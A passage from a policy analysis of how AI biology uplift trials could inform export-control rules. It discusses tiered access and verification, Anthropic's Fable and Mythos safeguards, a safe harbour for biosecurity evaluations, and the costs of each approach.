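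Anthropic already uses a private version of this trigger. According to its September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company kept its Mythos 5 safeguards for Mythos 5.1 because the model did not reach the next risk tier. The judgement covered the whole model, and no one had to decide the status of any particular answer first.

The main weakness is that a model could stay below the threshold on average and still give a few dangerous answers. A threshold could also burden harmless uses of a powerful model, which was the ACLU's objection to the ENFORCE Act. Developers can reduce that burden by restricting only certain subjects for some users.

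### Matching users to answers

In a tiered access system, the answers a model gives depend on both the subject and the user. Under Wybitul's proposal, most answers would need no verification. For advanced bioengineering and similar subjects, users would need an email address from their organisation and confirmation from one of its authorised representatives. If an unverified user asked for a clearly restricted answer, the system would refuse and explain which credential was missing. In borderline cases, it would give the answer and log it for review.

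Anthropic's separate terms for Fable and Mythos are a working example. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 for elementary biology and medical questions, but its safeguards send questions about life sciences research and development to a less capable Opus model. Scientists who pass Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program can ask Mythos those questions. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government.

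The current version keeps this division. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations have access to Mythos, and Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference is small, but a benchmark that covers many sciences is a poor measure of how often the safeguards hinder a virologist.

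Sending a question to a weaker model withholds only the stronger model's extra capability. On a harmless protein-design task, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6 percent. If the gap were that narrow on dangerous tasks, most of the protection would have to come from Opus's own safeguards. An uplift trial could measure that gap directly by giving one group Mythos and another group the model that unverified users get.

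Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, who apply for the one that suits their work. All three include the company's most capable models but differ in what the safeguards block. A biology programme could use similar tiers, with one for routine protein design and a higher one for work on listed pathogens.

Verification shows who someone is more reliably than what they intend. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, in 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A scientist who intends to develop weapons could hold a genuine post at a legitimate institute, so tiered access still requires monitoring after users are verified.

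Nationality plays no role in Wybitul's proposal. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, while working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners. But an American organisation can employ foreign scientists, and giving one of them a controlled answer is still a deemed export. The problem would grow if one check covered a whole laboratory. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted subscription that works this way. The company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its other researchers.

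Commerce could close this gap by granting the authorisation to the organisation, as it did for Anthropic's trusted partners in June 2026. BIS could issue a licence that covered everyone in a verified laboratory except nationals of certain countries. The laboratory, as the employer, would check nationality.

### A condition for a safe harbour

The existing safe harbour proposal would cover biosecurity evaluations and work to fix the problems they reveal. In their 2025 article on how export control hampers safety evaluations, Bloomfield and colleagues ask BIS for a licence exception and DDTC for a matching ITAR exemption. Either would let approved organisations share controlled information with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. Bloomfield and colleagues also urge the agencies to solve the same problem for chemical, radiological and nuclear testing, which companies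 usually do at the same time.

The suggested conditions would limit the exception to people from specified low-risk countries. Organisations would need to have biosecurity procedures, screen staff, keep their evaluation records for government review, and undergo periodic audits. An official could check these conditions without knowing how much uplift the tests had found.

The conditions could still cause problems. A company that needed a specialist from a country outside the low-risk group would still have to apply for a licence. The evaluation records would hold a model's most dangerous answers in one place, so audits would have to check how securely the organisation stored them. The agencies would also have to define "evaluation", or a company could use the exception for ordinary product development. DDTC might be the more reluctant of the two agencies, because its existing exemptions allow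 little in biology.

This proposal would not protect a company that tested its model properly but accidentally sent a controlled answer to a foreign user. A wider safe harbour could, and limiting it to companies that had tested their models would keep some of the incentive to test that liability creates.

In the earlier example, a company expected to lose $5 million by testing and $1.5 million by skipping the trial. If a safe harbour let it keep selling a high-uplift model behind approved safeguards, with no loss of sales, testing would cost only the $2 million for the trial. Skipping the trial would still be cheaper, but only until the chance of detecting a violation passed about 13 percent, compared with about 33 percent without the safe harbour. A safe harbour would therefore work best alongside some outside checking.

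The protection should depend on how well the company tested, not on whether it found low uplift. Otherwise, the rule would reward small, noisy trials. Regulators could require the company to register its trial design in advance, use enough participants, test the model with its safeguards off and have an independent group do the grading.

Besides uplift, an official judging an accidental release would also want to know how often the company's filter misses controlled answers. The official could use the trial to decide how strict the filter had to be, and separate tests to check whether it met that standard. The safe harbour could waive civil penalties for the few violations that even a very good filter allows, if the company reported them and fixed the fault once it knew. It would not cover answers the company knew were controlled when it sent them.

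Courts and agencies could apply such a rule more easily than the output-by-output test. They would examine whether the company had taken proper care, which its records could show even if nobody could establish how much the answer had helped its reader. The drawback is that a careful company would face no penalty for a mistake that might have helped someone make a weapon. Congress could exclude the most dangerous subjects from the protection, but developers would then face strict liability where they most want relief.

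### How the uses compare

Trials of single answers would be by far the most expensive. If a test of one step in a task cost a tenth as much per person as the Active Site trial, testing one answer with 17 people in each group would cost about $42,000. Testing all 5,010 answers that the filter flagged in the earlier example would cost more than $200 million.

| Use of uplift results | Validity | Cost | Speed of updating | Ease of challenge |
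|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying each output | Weak, because existing trials don't isolate single answers | About $42,000 per answer | Weeks for each answer | Hard, because the exporter needs another trial |
| Choosing what to list | Moderate, if trials separate classes of information | About $11 million for ten classes | Probably years | Moderate, if officials publish their evidence |
| Triggering duties on a model | Strongest, because trials compare people with and without a model | About $2 million per trial | Perhaps twice a year | Moderate, because a rival test needs access to the model |
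| Qualifying for a safe harbour | Good evidence of care, weaker evidence about any one answer | A trial, filter tests and audits | Whenever the agency revises its testing standard | Easier, because records show whether the company met the conditions |

The estimates in the table assume that trials will continue to cost about as much as Active Site's did. How easily a result can be challenged also depends on who has to challenge it. A developer disputing a result for its own model has the model, the logs and probably the money for a second trial. A graduate student who wants to send one answer to a colleague abroad has none of these, but might be the exporter under the output-by-output test.
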